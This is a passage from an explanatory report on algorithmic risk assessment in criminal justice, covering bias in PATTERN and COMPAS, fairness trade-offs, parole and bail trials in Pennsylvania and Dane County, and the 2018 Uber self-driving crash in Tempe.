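Even correctly calculated scores can overestimate or underestimate risk for some groups. The 2024 review checked this for 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year, comparing each group with white people of the same sex and score. In the table, −6.6 means that Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, so PATTERN overestimated Black men's risk relative to white men's. Differences marked "ns" could easily be due to chance.

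| Group | General, men | General, women | Violent, men | Violent, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | −7.9 | +4.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 | +1.3 | +0.9 (ns) |
| Asian | −9.3 | −9.9 (ns) | −2.1 (ns) | −3.3 (ns) |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 | +1.4 (ns) | +2.2 (ns) |

PATTERN overestimates Black people's risk of general reoffending and underestimates their risk of violent reoffending. The Bureau of Prisons uses the higher of the two risk categories, so the errors don't cancel out. The general scale alone put 12 per cent of the women in the medium or high group.

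The gap for Black men was half a point among people released in 2014 and 2015, which could have been chance, but it grew to 2 points for those released in 2016 and 3 points for 2017. Version 1.3 did not cause it, since Hester and Labrecque found much the same pattern in the data behind the older version. The reviewers suggest that changes in how often police arrest each group may have contributed.

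These averages also understate the problem at the line between low and medium risk, where it matters most. The National Institute of Justice found that among women released in 2014 and 2015 with scores on that line, about 54 per cent of white women reoffended, compared with roughly 44 per cent of Black and Hispanic women.

PATTERN ranks people reasonably well by their risk of reoffending. In the 2019 group, 9.6 per cent of men rated minimum risk on the general scale reoffended within three years, compared with 31.4 per cent of those rated low, 58.9 per cent of those rated medium and 77.5 per cent of those rated high. The violent scale gives a much weaker warning about individuals. Of the men it rated medium or high, 68 per cent had no arrest for a violent offence in the three years after release.

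### COMPAS in Broward County

ProPublica published the best-known test of COMPAS, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016). Its reporters got hold of the scores that Broward County, Florida, had given to over 7,000 people after their arrests in 2013 or 2014, then looked up which of them faced new charges within two years. The scores helped judges there decide on bail rather than parole, so a wrongly high score could keep someone in jail before trial.

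ProPublica's article opened with two arrests for petty theft. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80 in all, and COMPAS rated her high risk. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and was rated low risk. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for a warehouse break-in. Any tool will sometimes produce pairs like this, so the totals are better evidence. In those totals, both medium and high scores count as flags.

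| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False alarms, as a share of those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Misses, as a share of those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Angwin and colleagues focused on the middle two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score.

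Northpointe based its reply on the last row. Roughly six in ten flagged defendants of either race went on to reoffend, with a slightly higher rate among flagged Black defendants. On this view, the scores were close to calibrated for both groups, so a judge had no reason to read them differently for a Black defendant than for a white one.

### Why both sides can be right

Both sets of figures come from the same data, and the arithmetic connects them. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who reoffend, and d the detection rate, meaning the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. Then

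$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times d$$

In a hypothetical example, a tool has PPV and d both at 0.6 for each of two groups of 1,000 people, so it treats the groups identically in Northpointe's sense. Half of the first group reoffend, compared with 30 per cent of the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
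| Of these, flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged people, if 60% of them reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| False alarms | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False alarm rate | 40% | 17% |

The first group has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people, and the same 40 per cent of those flags are mistaken. The group also has fewer people who would not have reoffended, so the mistakes affect a larger share of them. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, derived the formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). It shows that when groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can give them equal PPVs, equal false alarm rates and equal miss rates at the same time.

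In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate.

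In Broward County, this conflict explains most of the gap. If white defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants, with their PPV and detection rate unchanged, their false alarm rate under the formula would have been 38 per cent instead of 23.5.

On PATTERN's general scale for men, the false alarm rate is 41 per cent for Black men and 19 per cent for white men. If white men reoffended at the same rate as Black men, their false alarm rate would rise only to 25 per cent. PATTERN also detects 77 per cent of the Black men who reoffend, against 63 per cent of the white men, and allowing for that raises the figure to 31 per cent. The last 10 points come from a lower PPV for Black men, 66 per cent against 72 per cent for white men. Taking these steps in another order would change the split somewhat. Still, a good part of the gap seems to come from overestimating Black men's risk, and a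 better tool could reduce that part. The whole gap therefore can't be excused on the grounds that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness, though the 2024 review is right about that.

Which measure should count for more depends on who is asking. An official assessing a flagged prisoner wants to know how likely that man is to reoffend, which is what PPV measures. A man who will not reoffend cares about the false alarm rate, his chance of being flagged anyway, which in Broward County was nearly twice as high if he was Black. Equal false alarm rates would generally require a different cut-off for each race, so two people with the same score could be treated differently, which would be hard to defend under US law.

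Moving the cut-off for everyone is easier. When the Attorney General approved version 1.3 in 2022, he also changed the cut-offs on the general scales. For women, the medium category now starts at 39 points instead of 35. With the earlier cut-offs, the false alarm rate for Black men released in 2017 was 50 per cent and the miss rate was 14 per cent. With the new ones, the rates for Black men released in 2019 were 41 and 23 per cent. Some of the change may reflect the different years, but a higher cut-off should reduce false alarms and increase misses in roughly this way. Whether fewer false alarms are worth the extra misses depends on how much harm each error does, as in Elkan's rule.

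The reoffending rates in these calculations are also uncertain, because both tools count arrests or charges, and police don't catch everyone who offends. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference between the groups comes from policing, and a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate how often Black people commit crimes. In September 2023, the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect data on convictions instead. Those data might remove some of the bias, but courts can only convict people the police have caught. In August 2024, the National Institute of Justice still did not know when the data would be ready.

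## Pennsylvania and Dane County: what officials do with a risk score

A wrong risk score causes harm only when someone acts on it. TIGER binds Louisiana's parole board, but many boards and judges can follow a score, adjust for it or ignore it. Error rates like those for PATTERN and COMPAS therefore describe only part of a system in which an official makes the final decision. Researchers have been able to study how officials respond to scores in Pennsylvania, where delays left some parole hearings without a forecast, and in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the last digit of a case number determined whether the judge saw a score.

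### Forecasts for Pennsylvania's parole board

By early 2009, people on parole in Pennsylvania had shot dead two police officers and committed two other murders. The state reviewed its parole system, and the National Institute of Justice paid for a forecasting tool to help the parole board. Richard Berk, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, both worked on the tool and evaluated it in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (2016).

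The tool is a random forest, a collection of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree learns from a random part of the past records and classifies a prisoner using a series of questions, for instance about age and then earlier arrests. It then votes for one of three outcomes after release: an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for any other crime, or no arrest. The outcome with the most votes becomes the forecast. "Violent" covers murder, rape, robbery and arson, but also simple assault.

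The board also saw a reliability rating, which was high if the winning outcome got more than half of the votes, medium if it got between 40 and 50 per cent, and low if it got less. If 45 per cent of the trees voted for arrest for a violent offence, 35 per cent for arrest for another offence and 20 per cent for no arrest, the board would see a medium-reliability forecast of violence, although most of the trees had voted for something else. The rating measures how consistently the algorithm gives the same answer, not how often the answer is right.

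### Putting a price on each error

Berk had argued in *Balancing the costs of forecasting errors in parole decisions* that parole forecasters almost always treated the two kinds of error as equally costly, usually without realizing they had made a choice. Pennsylvania's board members chose the cost ratios themselves, according to the journal version of Berk's evaluation (2017). The working paper does not give the ratios.

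Developers often build such a ratio into a random forest by changing the mix of records that each tree learns from. If violent reoffenders make up a larger share of those records than of the population, more trees will predict violence in doubtful cases. The developers adjust the mix until the forest produces the intended number of false alarms for each miss on the test data.

Popp (2017), in a magazine profile of Berk, gives numbers for a related tool that Berk built for Philadelphia's probation department. It forecast who would face a charge of homicide or attempted homicide within two years. Officials first decided that a miss was 10 times as costly as a false alarm. Among 30,000 test cases, 322 people faced such a charge. The forest caught 137 of them, missed 185 and raised 1,764 false alarms, or 9.5 for every miss. (Popp presents the 1,764 as everyone the forest flagged, but his totals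 only add up to 30,000 if they are the false alarms alone.)

In use, the 10-to-1 ratio flagged far more people than the department could supervise closely, so it switched to 2.5 to 1. If correct decisions cost nothing, Elkan's rule turns a ratio of k to 1 into a decision threshold of

$$p^* = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

The change therefore raised the threshold from about 9 per cent to about 29 per cent. The reason was that the department had run out of staff, not that anyone had decided homicides mattered less.

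Philadelphia could tolerate many false alarms because, as the Bureau of Justice Assistance explains, each one meant closer supervision and more services than the person needed. A parole board using the same forecasts would probably need a lower ratio, since its false alarms, like TIGER's, can mean extra years in prison.

### Whom the board released

While the state was introducing the forecasts, some arrived too late for the hearing, and Berk used those cases as a comparison group. Among 14,283 prisoners at their first parole hearing, the board released 62 per cent of those without a forecast and 58 per cent of those with one.

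Across all types of hearing, 54 per cent of the prisoners with a forecast were serving time for a violent crime, compared with 34 per cent of those without, because staff had prepared the violent cases first. The board paroled 52 per cent of violent offenders and 62 per cent of others. The larger share of violent offenders among prisoners with a forecast would alone lower that group's release rate by about 2 points, half of the observed gap.

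Berk therefore separated the two kinds of prisoner. The table covers only forecasts with high reliability.

| Current offence | Forecast | Paroled, board had no forecast | Paroled, board had the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not violent | Violent arrest | 54% | 39% |
| Not violent | Other arrest | 51% | 52% |
| Not violent | No arrest | 70% | 73% |
| Violent | Violent arrest | 40% | 41% |
| Violent | Other arrest | 47% | 45% |
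| Violent | No arrest | 58% | 60% |

Even without the forecasts, the board was more likely to release prisoners whom the model rated safe. It already had much of the same information from their criminal records, their conduct in prison and an older risk score.

The first row is the exception. The parole rate fell by 15 percentage points for prisoners who were not serving time for violence but were forecast to commit it, the group for which a forecast would give the board new information. It also fell, from 61 to 43 per cent, for violent offenders with a medium-reliability forecast of violence. Berk doesn't test these differences or give the size of each group, and he concludes that the overall pattern of release did not change.

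He did think the forecasts had changed individual decisions. To check, he fitted a second model to the board's decisions in cases with forecasts, then applied it to 5,153 cases without them. The model predicted that, with forecasts, the board would have refused 17 per cent of the people it had paroled and paroled 48 per cent of those it had refused.

These figures are much weaker than they look. Together they imply reversals in about 29 per cent of the board's decisions, but Berk's models of the board mispredicted about 30 per cent of its decisions, so the reversals could all be model errors. They also imply a release rate of about 70 per cent with forecasts, when the real rate was 58 per cent. Berk warns against taking the figures literally, but he still infers that a substantial number of prisoners might have had a different decision.

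### Did rearrests fall?

For rearrests, Berk compared 10,381 people released between 2011 and 2013, before and after most hearings had forecasts. His model was

$$\log\frac{P(\text{violent arrest})}{P(\text{no arrest})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 d$$

where d is the date of the hearing and T is 1 if it came after the change and 0 if it came before. The date term absorbs any steady trend, leaving β₁ to measure a sudden jump. A second equation does the same for non-violent arrests.

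After the change, the odds of a violent arrest, relative to no arrest, fell by 34 per cent from about 0.05, and the odds of a non-violent arrest fell by 19 per cent from about 0.48. Per 1,000 people released, that works out to a fall from 33 to 23 violent arrests and from 314 to 273 non-violent arrests. The total share arrested fell from about 35 to 30 per cent.

It is hard to see how the forecasts could have caused this fall in rearrests, though if they did, they prevented a good deal of crime with hardly any change in the number of people in prison. If the board had replaced 17 per cent of its releases with people it would otherwise have refused, as the second model implied, 37 per cent of the newly paroled would have had a forecast of no arrest, compared with 30 per cent of the newly refused. Even if every forecast came true, this swap would lower rearrests by only about 1 point, not 5.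 Berk acknowledges that the fall might seem too good to be true. He suggests that chance may have helped, and that explaining the forecasts to board members may have led them to read the ordinary files more carefully.

Other changes at the same time could have produced the drop. Berk knew of none, but a reviewer for the journal raised the Justice Reinvestment Initiative, a package of criminal justice reforms. When Berk allowed for a curved trend over time, the estimates stayed about the same size but became too imprecise to rule out no effect.

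The timing is uncertain too. According to Berk, the forecasts started in July 2012 and reached every hearing by December. But according to Berk and Fink's 2016 report to the board on the same project, *An Evaluation of the Impact of Machine Learning Forecasts on Board Decisions*, only board members received forecasts for the first five months, and they interviewed only violent offenders. The hearing examiners who interviewed everyone else started receiving forecasts in March 2013. If so, Berk's "after" group includes many people whose examiners never saw a forecast. Including them would normally make a real effect look smaller, so a sharp drop in late 2012 is harder to attribute to the forecasts.

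### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. In the Dane County trial, a court clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and staff gave the judge a printout of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) before the bail hearing only if the case number was even. The PSA uses nine factors, covering criminal history and age, to score the risks that an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then combines the scores with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a "signature bond", a promise to return to court without paying money upfront. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases, with a year of follow-up.

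| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Given a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Chance could easily have produced each of these differences. The judge may still have used the printout, since the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70 per cent of cases without it and 76 per cent with it. When the formula recommended cash bail, the share of people who got it rose from 43 to 52 per cent. When it recommended a signature bond, the share who got cash bail anyway fell from 15 to 11 per cent. The two shifts cancelled out in the overall bail rate, so a court that tracked only that rate would have missed them.

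Imai and colleagues also asked whether the effect differed among three types of arrested people: those who would offend only if released on easy terms, those who would offend whatever the judge decided, and those who would not offend in either case. Nobody can observe a person's type, because each person gets only one decision. Estimating how many people belong to each type requires assuming that the recorded data include every factor that affects both the judge's decision and the person's later conduct. That assumption could fail because judges also read a police affidavit and sometimes heard about the person's job and family, so the researchers tested how much their results depended on it.

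They found some signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with risky men. In the raw counts, the share of women given cash bail fell from 21 to 16 per cent, while the share of men rose from 26 to 28. Almost all of the change among women came from 154 non-white women, so it may well be due to chance. Sex is not an input to the PSA, so if the effect is real, it came from how the judge used the scores, and an audit of the formula would not have found it.

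### Counting errors that nobody saw

Selective labels make it hard to tell whether the PSA made decisions more accurate, because no one knows how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found a way around this problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They count a miss when someone released on a signature bond offends, and a false alarm when the judge sets cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond.

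Because the case numbers were effectively random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Each of those people either gets one, and the court sees the good behaviour, or gets cash bail and becomes a false alarm. So if the first number goes up by 7, the second must go down by 7:

$$\text{FA}_{\text{with}} - \text{FA}_{\text{without}} = \text{G}_{\text{without}} - \text{G}_{\text{with}}$$

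FA is the share of false alarms, and G is the share of people who got a signature bond and behaved well. The counts for new crimes in the first analysis give an example.

| Per 1,000 cases | Without the PSA | With the PSA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (misses) | 224 | 213 | −11 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 524 | 531 | +7 |
| Needless cash bail (false alarms) | Unknown | Unknown | −7 |

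The court still doesn't know how many false alarms there were, but it can estimate how the number changed. In this simple calculation, the PSA reduced errors by about 17 per 1,000 cases, plus or minus about 70. The same calculation for missed court dates and violent crimes gives small increases in errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues used updated data and adjusted for the details of each case, and found no significant change in accuracy for any of the three outcomes.

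The method assumes that a printout in one case did not affect the judge's decision in another. A judge who sees scores in half of all cases might learn to guess them in the other half, which would hide some of the effect. The researchers limited the analysis to each person's first arrest in the trial to reduce this problem, and earlier checks had found no sign of it. Cash bail is also an imperfect stand-in for jail, because some people pay it and go home, while others with a signature bond stay in custody for another reason.

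### The recommendation without the judge

The trial had no group in which bail was set by the formula alone, but the formula's recommendations are on record for every case. In the 943 cases that the judge decided without the PSA, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation 284 times. In 195 of those, the formula recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, so the court could see what happened next. In the other 89, the judge set cash bail, and nobody knows what would have happened with a signature bond.

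Suppose that 10 per cent of the 195 committed a violent crime. The formula would have been right about roughly 20 of them and the judge about 175, a difference of 156 before rounding. Even if the formula was right about all 89 others, whose outcomes are unknown, it would make 67 more errors than the judge. If an outcome occurred in 30 per cent of the 195, the judge's lead among them would fall to 78, and the 89 unknown cases could reverse it. The random assignment provides some information about those cases, because the judge released some similar people in the other group.

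Following the formula's recommendation every time would have caused many more false alarms (needless cash bail) than the judge did, and significantly more errors overall for violent crime. The difference in misses was generally too small to detect. For violent crime, the judge did better if a needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a miss. For missed court dates, the ratio had to be at least 1.63. At lower ratios the data were inconclusive, and the formula did not clearly do better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. Someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as a needless bail order, a ratio of 0.1, therefore can't tell from this trial whether the judge or the formula should decide.

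The comparison is partly unfair to the PSA. Its scores estimate risk, but the formula that turns them into a recommendation also includes the county's choices about how much risk to accept. The trial shows that Dane County's combination of scores and formula was too harsh compared with the judge, but it doesn't show how well the scores themselves rank people.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Meta's language model Llama 3 and asked it to choose between bail and release. Its decisions were also harsher than the judge's, and it made more errors overall. The test used one prompt and a model that is now old, and it left out the affidavit and the lawyers' arguments, so it is weak evidence of what current models could do.

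The researchers then looked for cases in which the judge should see the PSA or follow it. The best rule they found used the PSA only for people with high scores on nearly everything, and it cut the error rate by only about 1 percentage point. Ben-Michael and colleagues published the method in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The trial results above cover only about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled, so the final figures could differ.

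### Evidence from other places

Trials like this are rare. Ben-Michael and colleagues contrast theirs with observational research on courts that had already adopted a score, such as work by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. Researchers have done observational studies of judges in Kentucky and Virginia. Such studies can compare courts that adopted a score early with those that adopted it late, or people just above and below a cut-off. They can cover far more judges than one county has and follow them for longer, which matters if judges return to their old habits. But a legislature that introduces a score often changes other rules at the same time, and researchers may not be able to separate the effects using court records.

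*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment tools in criminal courts, concludes that the tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It separates three questions that people often confuse: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and how judges respond to it. The review finds large gaps in the evidence on the third question, especially on how responses vary between judges and courts.

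Risk scores can have a larger effect when an agency builds new working rules around them. In 2007 Philadelphia's probation department randomly assigned some of about 1,600 people whom Berk's tool had rated low-risk to lighter supervision. Those people saw an officer every six months instead of about once a month, and each officer handled 400 people instead of 150. Reoffending over the next year did not differ meaningfully between the two groups, and the department reorganised its supervision accordingly. Because the trial tested only the lighter supervision, it doesn't show whether the tool chose people better than officers would have.

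### Would a model have decided better?

None of this shows that officials decide well. In *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions*, Laqueur and Copus argue that parole boards keep many people in prison who could safely be released. They studied New York, where the law has directed the board since 2011 to focus on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending. They combined several machine-learning methods to predict whether people released between 2012 and 2015 would be arrested within three years, either for any offense or for a violent felony. They then used these predictions to estimate how much society loses when the board bases its decisions on something other than risk.

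Selective labels are a problem here too. Calling a refusal a mistake assumes that the refused prisoner would have behaved like released prisoners with a similar record. Suppose the board considers 1,000 people whose files look the same. It releases 300, and police later arrest 60 of them, or 20 per cent. A model would predict 140 arrests among the other 700. But if the board noticed warning signs at the interviews that weren't recorded in the data, the true figure might be 245, or 35 per cent. The model could also be too pessimistic, if what the board noticed was irrelevant or if it refused people out of prejudice.

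Differences between board members offer a way to check the model's predictions. If officials assign cases at random, as Louisiana does, a strict member and a lenient one see similar prisoners. Suppose the strict member votes to release 30 of every 100 people, and 18 per cent of those released are later arrested. The lenient member votes to release 50, and 22 per cent are later arrested. For every 100 cases, that makes 5.4 arrests under the strict member and 11 under the lenient one. If the lenient member would release everyone the strict one would, the 20 extra people account for 5.6 arrests, a rate of 28 per cent. One can then compare that rate with the model's prediction for those 20 people. This method can't check predictions for people whom every member would refuse to release.

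A correct prediction that a prisoner is low-risk doesn't prove that the board was wrong to refuse him parole. The board may think he has not served long enough for his crime. The refusal could still be a bad decision, but the disagreement would be about punishment, and a better forecast would not resolve it. An arrest is also an imperfect measure of offending, as it was for PATTERN.

Berk reports that police arrested 58 per cent of Pennsylvania's released prisoners within two years, and projects that the figure would have been about 27 per cent if the board had released only people with a forecast of no arrest. But that rule would probably have released far fewer people, and a board can always lower its rearrest rate by keeping more people in prison. In the groups whose decisions Berk's second model reversed, only 30 to 37 per cent had a forecast of no arrest, while the board was releasing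 about 60 per cent. Berk also puts arrests under supervision at about 33 per cent, and says that counting all arrests within two years added only a few more, but does not explain how this fits with the 58 per cent. If the rearrest rate was nearer 33 per cent, the forecasts' advantage would be much smaller.

### What an override does to the error count

A tool's accuracy, however well measured, does not predict what will happen when officials start using it. If an official overrides n of the tool's recommendations, and a share q of those overrides are right, the number of errors changes by

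$$\Delta = n(1-2q)$$

Suppose a tool makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases and an official overrides it 240 times, which is close to the override rate in Dane County.

| Overrides that are right | Errors removed | Errors added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 168 | 72 | 104 |
| 50% | 120 | 120 | 200 |
| 40% | 96 | 144 | 248 |

The tool is 80 per cent accurate in every row. A good reviewer halves the number of errors the tool would make alone, and a poor one increases it. An official who overrides the tool only to refuse parole will add false alarms and remove misses, which might look like an improvement to a board that never sees its false alarms.

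Berk opposes mandatory weight for forecasts, which Louisiana has adopted, because the model lacks information from the trial and from the victims. That is a good reason to let officials disagree with a score, provided someone checks whether their disagreements are right. Withholding the score at random in some cases, as Dane County did, is the most direct way to check, and it sacrifices little while the score's benefit is still in doubt.

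A judge at a bail hearing has the file and time to read it, but the person supervising a driverless car may have only a second or two to react and may be looking elsewhere. A remote assistant can also give the car a wrong answer.

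## Uber in Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian the software could not classify

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but she was looking down.

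An automated driving system works in four steps. Perception assigns a position and a label, such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian", to each object the sensors detect. Prediction estimates where each object will go next. Planning picks a path and speed that avoid the predicted paths, and control carries out the plan through the steering, throttle and brakes. A mistake in an early step affects all the later ones. In Tempe the sensors worked, but the software gave Herzberg the wrong labels, used them to predict the wrong paths, and planned to drive past her.

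### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. This timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
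| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
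| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software planned to steer round Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds there was no longer room, and the software detected an emergency for the first time. It delayed braking for a second, then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The car had slowed slightly before impact only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

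### Labels, paths and crosswalks

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its tracking history, the positions recorded so far. It discarded the history whenever the label changed. Suppose an object is 6 metres to the left of the car's lane and half a second later is 5.2 metres away. It is approaching at 1.6 metres per second and will reach the lane in a little over 3 seconds. If the label changes at the second reading, the software has only one position and can't calculate a speed or a direction from it.

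The software also used an object's label to predict how it would move. It treated any vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane as travelling along the lane, so it predicted that Herzberg's bicycle would move parallel to the car, although she was pushing it across the road. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

Even if the software had labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a person's movements, but only while it kept labelling that person a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg as one.

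Uber knew that people crossed in such places. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report* lists jaywalkers among the hazards that Uber trained its operators to handle, but the company left jaywalking out of its software. This is some evidence against the idea, implied by Varshney and Alemzadeh's argument, that serious failures come mainly from situations the data barely cover.

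### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or braking that increased faster than a set limit. In an emergency, a routine called action suppression held back the brakes for one second while the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The driver could take over during that second, but the system did not sound an alert telling her to do so.

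If the danger remained, the software braked up to its limit only if doing so would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. But an emergency by definition required more braking than the software could use, so waiting could help only if the danger eased or the driver acted. The car travelled about 19 metres during the one-second wait.

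According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres needlessly. Such false alarms can hurt people, since a driver behind may run into a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of these collisions. Passenger comfort may have mattered too. Streetsblog (2018) cited press reports that Uber was rushing to offer paid rides in Arizona by the end of the year and that, according to two anonymous sources, it had made the braking less sensitive to unidentified objects.

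A lender trades misses against false alarms by adjusting a probability threshold. Uber did so by requiring a danger to last for a second before the car braked, which filters out brief sensor errors but also turns some true alarms into misses. Because a miss can kill someone and a false alarm usually causes only a jolt, Elkan's rule would favour braking even when a collision is fairly unlikely. Uber's choice made sense only if the driver reliably caught what the software missed.

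Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. When the software registered the emergency, the car was a little over 20 metres from her. If the car had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 20 mph instead of 39. But the software also limited how fast braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second, so the impact speed would still have been over 30 mph. Uber later raised that limit to 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 25 mph. These rough calculations leave out the chance that she would have stepped clear of a slower car.

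Better prediction would have helped more. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The engineers had made some of the changes in that software with this crash in mind, so the simulation is weak evidence of how it would handle other unusual pedestrians.

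### The safeguards Uber removed

The test car was a Volvo XC90, which comes with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off whenever its own software was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, varying Herzberg's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had designed the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed that night. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting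 it.

Uber also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one in the autumn of 2017. Until then, one person had watched the road while the other recorded the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber said a new dashboard tablet let one person do both jobs, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reported that some employees had heard the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles. Uber denies that cost was a factor.

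The remaining operator worked with little oversight. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and Vasquez's supervisor told investigators that he had never reviewed hers. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. It fired nine and retrained the others. Two operators fired for taking photos told Wired that they would not have done it with a colleague in the car. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers, urging them to put a second person back in every car.

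### Why supervising drivers stop watching

People are poor at monitoring a machine that seldom fails. Researchers call the resulting loss of attention automation complacency, and the NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. The more reliable the machine, the more likely its supervisor is to miss a failure. For a supervised car,

$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{software misses}) \times P(\text{driver misses} \mid \text{software misses})$$

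Suppose the software misses one hazard in 1,000 and the driver misses a tenth of those, so one hazard in 10,000 leads to a crash. If engineers improve the software until it misses only one in 5,000, but the driver relaxes and misses half of the hazards the software misses, the crash rate stays the same.

Google ran into this problem in 2013, when it asked employees to test its cars on their commutes. They typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept. According to Wired, Google ended the experiment within weeks and decided to build cars that needed no human supervision.

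Vasquez had completed the Tempe route 73 times in autonomous mode. On her last trip the software prompted her to take over only once, 19 minutes before the crash. While the car was moving on public roads that night, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The final time, she looked down 6 seconds before impact, for about 5 seconds.

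It is less certain what she was looking at. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the dashboard tablet, but its log shows that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said she was looking at a staff messaging program on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The camera had filmed her putting a phone at the bottom of the console before the drive, but it didn't capture the screen. Uber banned drivers from using hand-held phones, so she would have broken its rules either way, but if she was reading work messages, Uber would be partly responsible for the distraction.

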